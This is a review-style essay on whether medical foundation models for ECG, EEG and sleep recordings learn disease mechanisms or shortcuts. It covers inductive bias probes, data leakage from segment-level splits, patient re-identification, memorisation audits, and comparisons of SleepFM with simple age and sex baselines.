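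Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Schelling started from an assumed mechanism and needed data to connect it to real cities. A trained network starts from data, so Jensen considers it already grounded in evidence. She says we still don't know which causal mechanism produces the dependencies it has found, and calls this "mechanism uncertainty". Her description fits the detectors of low ejection fraction. Their scores clearly carry information about how well the heart pumps, but we can't tell from the scores where that information comes from.

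According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, a person who uses a network's output to understand why something happened needs a largely correct explanation, free of irrelevant information, and good reason to accept it. They must also be able to draw inferences from the explanation, for instance about what would happen if the facts were slightly different. A network can meet these conditions only if it contains an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether theirs does. Beisbart's example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather only slightly less accurately than a leading conventional model. Their designers used almost no knowledge of how weather works, and someone who reads the forecast doesn't learn why it will rain. He allows that scientists can still use such networks in a more thorough investigation to gather facts that help explain the weather.

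### Testing what a network assumes

Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe, which tests, without looking inside a network, whether it has learned a particular law. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when several fit the data. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the one the network learns from it reveals this bias.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an ECG model on two recordings, one of heart A from a portable machine, labeled 1, and one of heart B from a clinic machine, labeled 0. The label could depend on the heart or on the machine. The researcher then gives the model a recording of heart A from the clinic machine. A model that sorts recordings by heart will predict 1, and one that sorts them by machine will predict 0. Both predictions fit the two labeled recordings, so the model's choice shows which difference it relies on.

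The full procedure repeats this many times:

1. Choose the hidden state that the network may have learned, such as the position of every piece on a game board.
2. Create many small datasets in which the label depends only on that state. When there are finitely many states, give each a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Record what every copy predicts for the same new inputs.
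5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

For yes-or-no labels, there are two measures:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same prediction for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are necessary, because a network that always makes the same prediction would have a perfect R-IB but a very poor D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. In the ECG example, a model that sorts by machine would do badly on both, because its prediction for the same heart would change with the machine, while different hearts recorded on one machine would all get the same prediction.

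For quantities that vary continuously, they measure how similarly the network treats two inputs i and j:

similarity(i, j) = −average of (prediction for i − prediction for j)²

The average is taken over all the fine-tuned copies. The researchers calculate the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They then group pairs of inputs by their similarity under the oracle and plot the network's average similarity for each group. If the network generalises as the oracle does, the points lie on a diagonal line.

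### Predicting planets without gravity

Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but not what would happen if something pushed it off course. Newton's laws predict both. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws.

The training data were 10 million generated sequences, each describing a solar system of up to ten planets that obey Newton's laws. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, the 109-million-weight model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Compared with a rule that repeats the planet's last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

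Vafa and colleagues then ran the probe with 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Each label was a number calculated from the state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network's points were far from the diagonal, and it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

A more direct test used the force between a planet and its star. According to Newton, this is

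F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, with the true force supplied for 1% of the positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same amount of data, so the labels contained enough information.

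Next they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. Two of them were

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Neither equation makes physical sense. The search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions instead. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no simple law. It is therefore safer to conclude that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law or any other single law than that the network had stored these equations.

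A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the path doesn't reveal the mass, which the force depends on. This could make the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem in several ways. In the solar-system test, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from every test system, so only the distance remained to be worked out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. That network also did poorly on the probe, and its predictions implied a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which weakens with distance but is not Newton's law.

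They also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) orbits with ten true force values each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though such models are trained on a great deal of physics text. The experiment was small, with only five solar systems, and used models from 2025.

### Board positions and legal moves

The other tests used two worlds with a finite number of states. In one, a marker moves left, right or not at all along a line of up to five positions. The other is the board game Othello, which the networks received only as a list of moves. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The table gives the results for that line and for Othello.

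| Network | Legal moves in Othello | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The networks play almost entirely legal moves, but they don't consistently use the board when they learn something new. Vafa and colleagues partly explained this by showing that the networks were more likely to treat different Othello boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places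 but still produced a board with the right legal moves, so it had learned roughly as much about the board as its training task required.

An ECG encoder trained to fill in hidden stretches of the trace may likewise not separate two hearts with different ejection fractions if their traces continue in the same way, because its training doesn't reward telling them apart.

A network that scores low on the probe can still be useful. Training on Othello moves left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged, at 0.703 compared with 0.708 for an untrained copy, and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624. Yet the trained version learned to tell which player had more pieces on the board with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the untrained copy. Across the network types, better probe scores correlated with better performance on three new tasks of this kind, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

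The scores also depend on settings such as the number of examples per dataset. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB on Othello rose to 0.862 and its D-IB fell to 0.363. With 500, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853. A single pair of scores is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as an untrained network tested in the same way.

### Why the network missed gravity

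Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design more than learning by prediction. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from the data.

Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the layout only roughly. The best linear map from its symbols to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network can't calculate 1/r² precisely without precise positions. They acknowledge that it could have stored the layout in a more complicated form. In smaller experiments with simple waves, fewer bins and more data both improved the layout. By their fitted formula, doubling the number of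 bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the layout equally good.

Their first remedy was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors build up as it predicts one position after another, so they added noise to the training positions, which taught it to cope with imperfect inputs. The resulting network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the stretch of the past that the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

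next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The planet's acceleration comes from the star's gravity, so a network that can compute this pull needs only the current and previous positions to predict the next one. With a long history, it can continue the curve without computing any force. Liu and colleagues report that networks with a short window developed internal representations of Newtonian force, while those with a long window kept fitting ellipses.

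This is good evidence that the failure was avoidable. But their simplified orbits, with one planet and a star whose pull never varies, are an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues set. They also chose the short window knowing that Newton's laws are local in time. For most diseases, nobody knows how long the window should be. An irregular rhythm may show up within seconds, while a sleep disorder may appear only in the pattern of a whole night. The sleep model Hypnos also predicts symbols, but they come from a learned code, so it may lose less of the layout.

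Another approach is to train the network to predict the hidden state directly. Gupta and Leslie (2025) did this with Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. Some of their networks learned to predict both the cube's state and the next move. These networks represented the cube more accurately and gained more from later training by trial and error, especially on harder positions. Nobody can observe the full state of a patient's heart as they can a cube's, but a simulator could provide the full state of a simulated heart.

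### What a test on a simulated heart would need

Vafa and colleagues did not apply their probe to recordings of the body. Doing so would require a simulator that produces realistic signals from a hidden state researchers can read. The equations of McSharry and colleagues would not be enough, because a network that passed a test based on them would have learned how the simulator generates the shape of a heartbeat signal. That is closer to Kepler's ellipses, which describe orbits without explaining them, than to a mechanism of heart failure.

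The simplest standard model of the circulation treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir that drains through narrow vessels:

C dP/dt = Q − P/R

P is the blood pressure, Q is the flow from the heart, C is how easily the arteries stretch and R is the resistance of the small vessels. Between beats, Q is zero and the pressure falls in proportion to exp(−t/RC). Researchers could simulate many people with different values of R and C and train a network to predict the next stretch of each pressure wave. They could then fine-tune copies of it on small datasets labelled with functions of R and C. For the equivalent of the force test, they would supply the value of RC for a few recordings and check whether symbolic regression on the network's predictions returns R × C.

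A fair probe would have to count two people as being in the same state if the network receives identical recordings from them. Suppose one person has arterial resistance R = 1 and compliance C = 1.5, and another has R = 1.5 and C = 1, in the usual units. If their hearts deliver the same flow, averaging 90 millilitres a second, their average pressures are 90 millimetres of mercury, which is normal, and 135, which is dangerously high. But RC is 1.5 seconds for both, so their pressure waves have the same shape. If the software rescales every recording to a common average and spread, as ECG-FM does with electrocardiograms, the two recordings become identical and no network can tell them apart.

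For heart failure, the simulator would also have to model how the electrical impulse spreads, how scar slows it and how the muscle contracts, and calculate an ECG from these. It should record each simulated heart on several simulated machines. Researchers could then run the probe with different candidate states, as Vafa and colleagues did with boards and legal moves, to see whether the network sorts recordings by the state of the ventricle, the machine used or just the shape of the QRS complex.

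Researchers could train a new network entirely on simulated hearts, which would show what a given training method can learn. Or they could use simulated hearts to test an existing model trained on patient data. This second test is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but a poor result would be ambiguous, since the model might fail only because simulated traces look unlike real ones. Sullivan's concern about outside evidence applies to the simulator too, because someone has to show that its scars and pressures behave like a patient's.

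The planet experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the law, but it doesn't show that any particular medical model has failed to learn a mechanism. Even a network that failed on simulated hearts might have learned from patient data something the simulator leaves out.

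## Evidence that models recognise patients instead of disease

Testing whether a model has memorised its patients is easier than testing whether it has learned a mechanism, because memorising patients doesn't help it predict disease in new ones. Researchers can train the same network twice, once with each patient's recordings split between the training and test sets and once with each patient's recordings kept in a single set, and compare the test scores.

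### How splitting by segment gives the answers away

Networks need many examples, and recording patients is expensive, so researchers usually cut each recording into short segments and treat every segment as a separate example. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) examined how this affects test scores. Its first dataset contained five minutes of resting EEG from each of 98 patients at a memory clinic. Cutting the recordings into two-second segments gives up to 150 per patient and about 14,700 altogether.

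Shuffling the segments exposes the test patients' labels during training, as dividing one woman's nine ECGs between the training and test sets does, but on a larger scale. If a researcher sets aside a tenth of the segments for testing, each patient has about 135 in the training set and 15 in the test set, all with the same label. A patient's segments also resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, which makes the patient easier for the model to recognise.

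Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If half the patients have the disease, and a network recognises the patient in a fraction q of the test segments and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q)/2

A network that recognises the patient in 90% of the segments therefore scores 95% without having learned anything about Alzheimer's disease.

Brookshire and colleagues measured this effect using an unchanged network design from an earlier study. They trained it on segments of EEG to distinguish 49 patients with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who complained of memory problems but showed no impairment on testing. When segments from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, the network was right 99.8% of the time. When they kept all of a patient's segments in the same set, accuracy fell to 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%), so the network may have been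 guessing. The Alzheimer's patients were also ten years older on average, so a network able to estimate age from the EEG should have done better than guessing, but this one apparently hadn't learned to do that either.

The EEG could still carry a trace of Alzheimer's disease despite this result. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) cites an expert panel that lists a slower and weaker alpha rhythm at the back of the head as a candidate marker. The network didn't learn a sign that worked on new patients, and it had fewer than 98 people to learn from, however many segments they supplied.

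In the second experiment, the network classified 1.5-second segments of recordings from 14 people with epilepsy as seizure or non-seizure. Its accuracy was 79.1% with a split by segment and 65.1% with a split by patient. The drop is smaller because every patient supplied segments of both kinds, so recognising the patient isn't enough to classify a segment. But with the split by segment, the network may still have learned what each patient's seizures look like, and segments from the same seizure could be in both the training and test sets.

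Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 studies, all published since 2018, that used deep learning to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions from EEG. Only 17 clearly kept every patient in one set. They classed 39 as splitting by segment, three as using both methods and four as unclear. The 39 may be somewhat too high, because it includes studies that described cutting recordings into segments but didn't mention splitting by patient. Splitting by segment was still common, and *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (2026) describes it as a continuing problem in research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease.

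### Shuffling the diagnoses

Some researchers defend splitting by record. They argue that in a small and varied group, a patient-level split can leave the training set without anyone who resembles a given test patient, and so make the score too low. If they are right, part of the fall from 99.8% to 53.0% could come from having too few patients.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test that separates the two explanations. They use the term identity confounding for a model's use of who a person is to predict that person's label. Their test works as follows:

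1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people in the study, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
2. Split the records at random, so that most people appear in both the training and the test set.
3. Train the model on the shuffled labels and measure its AUROC on the test records.
4. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000 shuffles) and compare the results with the AUROC for the true labels.

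After labels are shuffled between patients, a man with Parkinson's disease may be labelled healthy in all 100 of his recordings. His label is now unrelated to his disease, but all his recordings still share it, so a model can average more than 0.5 only by recognising people. A shortage of patients can't explain such a score, because the shuffled labels contain no disease signal that the model could have failed to learn.

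Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to smartphone voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it, each with at least 100 recordings. The AUROC still averaged about 0.95 when the diagnoses were shuffled. The score for the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the model was doing little or nothing beyond recognising the 22 voices. For finger-tapping recordings from 22 men, the shuffled scores were again well above 0.5, but the true score was higher than nearly all of them, which suggests that the model had learned something about the disease as well as the people.

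The shuffled scores fell as the number of people increased. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say this is because 240 voices are harder to tell apart than 22. That is plausible, but the larger groups also had fewer recordings per person (the minimum was 10 for the group of 240), so the model had less chance to learn each voice.

They concede that a shortage of people also weakened their own models when they split the data by patient, and they recommend recruiting more people while keeping the patient-level split. The shuffle test applies only when each person's diagnosis stays the same throughout, so it would not work unchanged on the seizure data. It also requires a model that others can retrain. When a score is published without data or code, readers have only the description of the split to go on. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review in which 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements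 had split their data by record.

### How much identity a heartbeat carries

Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025) give the largest demonstration that an ECG identifies the patient it came from, in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*. They used 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients at a Boston hospital and reduced each ten-second trace to a single typical beat. They then trained an encoder to turn each beat into 128 numbers, so that the numbers were closer together for two ECGs from the same person and further apart for ECGs from different people.

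They then tested the network on patients who were not in its training data. Given two ECGs, it correctly classified them as coming from the same person or different people 91.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder test, they gave it one ECG from a known person and used it to search a large anonymous collection for that person's other ECG. The table gives the share of searches in which the closest match was correct.

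| ECGs in the collection | Guessing | From the ECG alone | With sex and decade of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 79.2% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 62.6% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 40.0% | 54.7% |

Conspicuous heart disease doesn't explain these results, because the network did better on normal ECGs alone than on the whole group. Among normal ECGs, it picked out the same patient's ECG from 100 candidates in 89.4% of searches. Part of the match could come from the recording conditions, since all the ECGs came from one hospital and a patient may have returned to the same clinic and machine. Two outpatient recordings of one person matched more often (91.9%) than an outpatient and an inpatient recording (85.5%). This difference could reflect recording conditions, but acute illness also changes the ECG.

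Smaller studies give similar or higher figures, and *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* puts the range at 75% to 100%, depending on the device, the length of the recording and the interval between recordings. Some of these figures need caution. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% accuracy on about a hundred people from five merged public datasets. When the network could answer "unknown", it still wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to someone it had trained on. One of the datasets has seven people, and its device took 128 measurements a second, while the others took between 250 and 1,000. A network that recognised this dataset by its lower measurement rate would only have to choose among seven people.

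Researchers can also identify people from short EEG recordings. MobiHealthNews describes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found 17 studies that did this. Five of them gave the length of recording needed, which averaged 21 seconds.

The evidence for pulse waves is less direct. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, trained a foundation model on 3.41 million pairs of ECG and pulse-wave segments. Part of the training rewards the model for giving similar embeddings to segments from the same person, including segments recorded at different times and pairs of one ECG and one pulse-wave segment. They compare the result to a biometric fingerprint. Such training encourages an encoder to keep whatever is individual about a pulse wave, but it doesn't show how often someone could pick the right person out of 1,000.

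The evidence so far shows only that identity can be decoded. Macierzanka and colleagues trained their network to recognise people, but a disease model is not trained to do so. Whether it uses identity depends on whether identity helps to predict the labels, and splitting the data by segment ensures that identity helps.

Information that identifies a patient can also have a legitimate use. In the Boston data, patients whose own ECGs differed more from one another had a higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.22), and the difference between two ECGs about six months apart improved the predictions of an existing mortality model. Cardiologists make a similar comparison when they check a patient's new ECG against an old one. Unlike recalling a diagnosis, this comparison works for patients whose outcomes the model has never received.

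### What medical-record models store

Most direct tests of memorisation in health-care foundation models use hospital records, which represent each patient as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained to continue such sequences, by giving it the beginning of a patient's record from its training data and sampling many continuations.

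The more of a patient's record the prompt contained, the closer the model's continuations came to what had really happened to the patient. But the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results, which the model could have produced for almost anyone. The researchers then removed all codes for a sensitive condition from the prompt and counted how often the model produced that condition anyway. Age alone revealed almost nothing, but with 50 codes, the AUROC was 0.742 for infectious disease, 0.751 for substance abuse and 0.724 for mental illness. Flagging only patients for whom mental illness appeared in more than 30% of the continuations identified 11.4% of those who had one, and 72% of the flagged patients had one.

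A correct guess of this kind isn't necessarily memorised. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that a model should infer tuberculosis from weight loss and a cough, but not from high blood pressure and knee pain because a patient with those symptoms had tuberculosis in the training data. One prompt that led the model to predict HIV included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable clue. Another described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and soon left, and 31% of the model's continuations included alcohol abuse. The researchers flagged this case as suspicious, although falls are a plausible sign of heavy drinking.

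To distinguish memorisation from general trends, they changed only the details in the prompt that identify the patient. If the model predicts alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old but not for a 47-year-old with an otherwise identical prompt, it has probably memorised an individual patient. In the two examples they show in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions were similar for people of similar ages, so they concluded that the model was following general trends. The alcohol prediction fell for much older people, but a general link between drinking and age could also explain that. The test can miss memorisation if the model recognises a patient from an unusual series of codes and ignores the age.

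Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, added a comparison with patients outside the training data. They gave a similar model the shortest opening of a patient's record that no other training patient shared, and counted how often it then produced a diagnosis of depression. At the best stage of training, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients with depression and 16.8% for new patients with depression. The model was no better at predicting depression in patients it had trained on than in new patients.

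They also tried a variation on the shuffled diagnosis, adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 training records and checking whether the model could recover it from the rest of the record. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for new ones. The labels had no connection to the patients' health, so the model had memorised a little. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they overtrained a model on 1,000 patients. That model recovered the labels of those patients with an AUROC of 1.000, but still scored 0.500 on new patients.

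The low figure for the large model is only partly reassuring for disease prediction. Records averaged about 1,270 items and the letter was just one of them, so forgetting it had little effect on the model's training loss. A disease classifier is trained to predict only the label, and may have only a few dozen patients to learn from. The record model's task was easier in one respect, because it was tested on exactly the records it had trained on, while a leaky ECG or EEG test requires a model to recognise a person from a new segment.

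Evidence on signal encoders themselves is harder to interpret. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell if a person's ECG had been part of an encoder's training data. Membership was easiest to detect in small groups and in groups from a single institution. But the people outside the training data came from other datasets, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have picked up differences in equipment or processing between datasets.

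### What a patient-level split proves

A model can't have stored a test patient's diagnosis if none of that patient's recordings were in the training data. Thapa and colleagues split their sleep data by participant, so recalled diagnoses can't explain their model's scores. Some models still do reasonably well when tested this way. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026), a study of 121 children, methods that used hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy once the data were split by child, but a small neural network still reached 72.7%.

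The model can't have reached 72.7% by memorising children, but it could have used a shortcut or a proxy. Brookshire and colleagues mention a data-mining competition in which the patient's ID number helped to predict breast cancer, possibly because the organisers had combined records from several institutions. A rule about ID numbers would work on new patients from the same collection, so a patient-level split would not expose it. Their own seizure experiment could have a similar problem. They took the non-seizure segments from the start of each recording, so anything that changes during a recording, such as drowsiness or electrode contact, could help to distinguish the two classes in new patients too.

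Stable personal traits can also mislead a model, even if it has not memorised anyone's diagnosis. Suppose the patients in a small study have thicker skulls than the healthy volunteers, so their EEG is weaker at the scalp. Because the training and test patients come from the same group, this pattern may hold in both, and it would disappear only in another group. Lin and colleagues call this the "Identity Trap". In three EEG foundation models tested on four small datasets, they found that differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the embeddings as they would in random numbers. Fine-tuning the models to predict the label increased that share in every case.

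In two of the datasets, each person was recorded under both labels, for example at rest and while doing mental arithmetic. In these datasets, removing the directions in the embedding that identified people improved prediction of the label by 6 to 12 percentage points in the main comparisons. Information about identity had therefore been obscuring the label.

In a third dataset, on chronic stress, 14 of the 17 people each had a single label across all their recordings. An earlier evaluation, which had the same people in the training and test sets, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.90 with its best random split and 0.67 with its worst. When Lin and colleagues put each person's recordings in only one of the two sets, three foundation models and five simpler methods scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

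Lin and colleagues recommend recording the same person in both states where possible, because a stable trait such as skull thickness then can't predict the label. For example, a sleep researcher can record volunteers after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Researchers can't record the same patient with and without Alzheimer's disease a week apart, so for such diseases Lin and colleagues recommend looking for physiological evidence from outside the model.

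## Comparisons with simple predictors and matched groups

Keeping all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set prevents a model from scoring well by memorising diagnoses, but it can still do well on new patients by estimating something simple about them, such as their age. One check is to see how well a simple model predicts the disease from that characteristic alone. A stricter check is to compare only people with and without the disease who are alike in that characteristic.

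### How well age can do alone

Suppose a study follows 10,000 people. Half are 40 years old and have a 2% risk of a disease, and half are 70 and have a 20% risk, so 100 of the younger people and 1,000 of the older people fall ill. A model that uses the ECG only to estimate age gives all the 70-year-olds the same score and all the 40-year-olds the same lower score.

Pairing each of the 1,100 people who fall ill with each of the 8,900 who don't gives 9.79 million pairs. In 4.9 million of them, a 70-year-old who falls ill is paired with a healthy 40-year-old, and the model ranks them correctly. In 0.4 million it is the other way round, and the model is wrong. In the remaining 4.49 million, both people are the same age and have the same score. AUROC counts a tie as half a correct answer, so

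AUROC = (4.90 + 4.49/2) / 9.79 = 0.73

Within either age group every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose the ECG also contains a sign of the disease itself. At either age, the sign appears in 60% of the people who will fall ill and 20% of those who won't.

| What the model uses | AUROC, everyone | AUROC within each age group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| The sign of disease | 0.70 | 0.70 |
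| Both | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The ECG adds information beyond age, but a researcher can see this only by combining the sign with age or by scoring people of the same age separately. Comparing the two models' overall scores would hide it, because the model that detects the disease scores lower than the one that only estimates age. The AUROC gains in the table also aren't additive. Age alone is 0.23 better than guessing and the sign alone is 0.20 better, but together they are only 0.32 better. Subtracting one AUROC from another therefore doesn't give the share of a score that comes from age.

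### SleepFM against age, sex and body mass

Thapa and colleagues made this comparison for SleepFM on a very large scale. They trained the model on more than 585,000 hours of sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. In the pretraining exercise, the network receives five minutes of one kind of signal, such as brain activity, and has to match it with the other signals from the same five minutes. The penalty for stretch k is

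loss = −log [ exp(s(k,k)/τ) / Σₘ exp(s(k,m)/τ) ]

Here s(k,m) is the similarity between the embedding of the brain activity in stretch k and the average embedding of the heart, breathing and muscle signals in stretch m. The sum covers the 32 stretches in a batch, and the constant τ controls how heavily the most similar mismatched stretches count. The loss is small when the brain activity resembles the signals recorded at the same time more than any others. Anything that a person's brain waves and heartbeat have in common, probably including age, can help lower the loss.

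To predict disease, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to summarise the whole night, add the patient's age and sex, and give a risk for each of 1,041 diagnostic categories. On 5,019 held-out Stanford patients, the C-index and the six-year AUROC were both at least 0.75 for 130 categories. The C-index was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death and 0.80 for heart failure.

The simplest comparison model was a small network that received only age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and race or ethnicity. Another was a copy of SleepFM trained without pretraining on the recordings plus age and sex. The table gives the average AUROC over six years for some of the disease groups.

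| Disease group | Age, sex, BMI, race or ethnicity | Trained from scratch, with age and sex | SleepFM, signals only | SleepFM, with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Musculoskeletal | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Blood | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Respiratory | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
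| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

For tumours, a night of recordings predicts no better than four facts from a registration form. SleepFM may be estimating age and sex from the signals. Thapa and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a small network on the frozen embeddings, which estimated age with an average error of 7.33 years and identified sex with an AUROC of 0.86. But the worked example shows that a model can also do no better than simple predictors when it has detected a real sign of disease. The score rises to 0.76 when the model has both the signals and the patient's exact age and sex, which suggests that the recordings add a little information.

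The neurological result is stronger evidence because SleepFM's signals alone beat the baseline by 0.08. A model that had only learned to estimate age and sex, with some error, should not do better than one that knows them exactly. Death is also a useful outcome to compare because recording it depends less on whether someone sees a doctor than recording a diagnosis does. SleepFM had a C-index of 0.84 for death (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.87), compared with 0.79 for the baseline (0.75 to 0.82). The recordings helped, but the 0.84 alone doesn't show that a model without them came within 0.05.

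All of this depends on the baseline making good use of its inputs, and there are signs that it didn't always. For developmental delays, the baseline's C-index was 0.58, against 0.80 for SleepFM. Doctors mostly diagnose developmental delays in children, and the Stanford patients were between 2 and 96 years old, so age alone should have predicted these diagnoses well. For disorders of the nerves and muscles, the baseline scored 0.42, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the confidence interval includes 0.5. The baseline was a single small network that predicted all the diseases at once, and it received race or ethnicity as one number, which is a poor way to represent unordered groups. A separate model for each disease, with a flexible curve for age, would be a fairer comparison and might shrink SleepFM's advantage for some diseases.

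*Stanford Sleep Bench* (Kjaer, Thapa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of pretraining a sleep model on 17,467 recordings from a large clinic. The two methods that match signals with one another had the lowest errors in estimating age, 6.20 and 6.53 years, and the highest average C-index for diseases and death, 0.74. The two with the largest age errors, 8.73 and 9.41 years, had the lowest C-indices, between 0.62 and 0.64. This pattern would be expected if the models used age as a proxy for disease risk, but a generally better encoder would also do better at both tasks. One method that removes noise from the signal estimated age nearly as well as the best two, with an error of 6.67 years, but its C-index was only 0.70. Age is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the methods.

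### Cancers that only one sex gets

Thapa and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for both prostate and breast cancer, among SleepFM's highest scores. But they describe scoring men and women together, with no separate results for each, and the model receives each patient's sex as an input.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the Stanford Sleep Bench data, about 60% of the patients are men. If the SleepFM test group has the same mix, a model that knows only sex ranks every man above every woman for prostate cancer. It is right in the 40% of pairs where the healthy person is a woman and ties in the rest, so its AUROC is

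0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70

For breast cancer, which men rarely get, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. To reach 0.90 overall, the model would need an AUROC of about 0.83 among men for prostate cancer and about 0.75 among women for breast cancer. Age could account for much of that performance within each sex, because the clinic's patients include children and young adults, who rarely get either disease.

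SleepFM may still have learned something about cancer. Thapa and colleagues cite research linking sleep patterns with both cancers, but they acknowledge that older age strongly predicts cancer and that SleepFM's gains over the baselines were modest in this group. The AUROC among men aged 60 to 70 would be far more informative than the 0.90.

SleepFM's C-index for senile dementia was 0.99, but the baseline already scored 0.87. The group ranges from toddlers to people in their nineties, so most comparisons are between an old person who develops dementia and someone much younger. These comparisons are easy for any model that has information about age.

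### Early diagnosis or late paperwork

SleepFM's seven-day rule still includes diseases that doctors were already investigating at the time of the sleep study. Someone whose memory has been failing for a year might see a neurologist, have a sleep study as part of the investigation, and be diagnosed with dementia three weeks later. A high risk score for this person would count as a correct prediction of future dementia.

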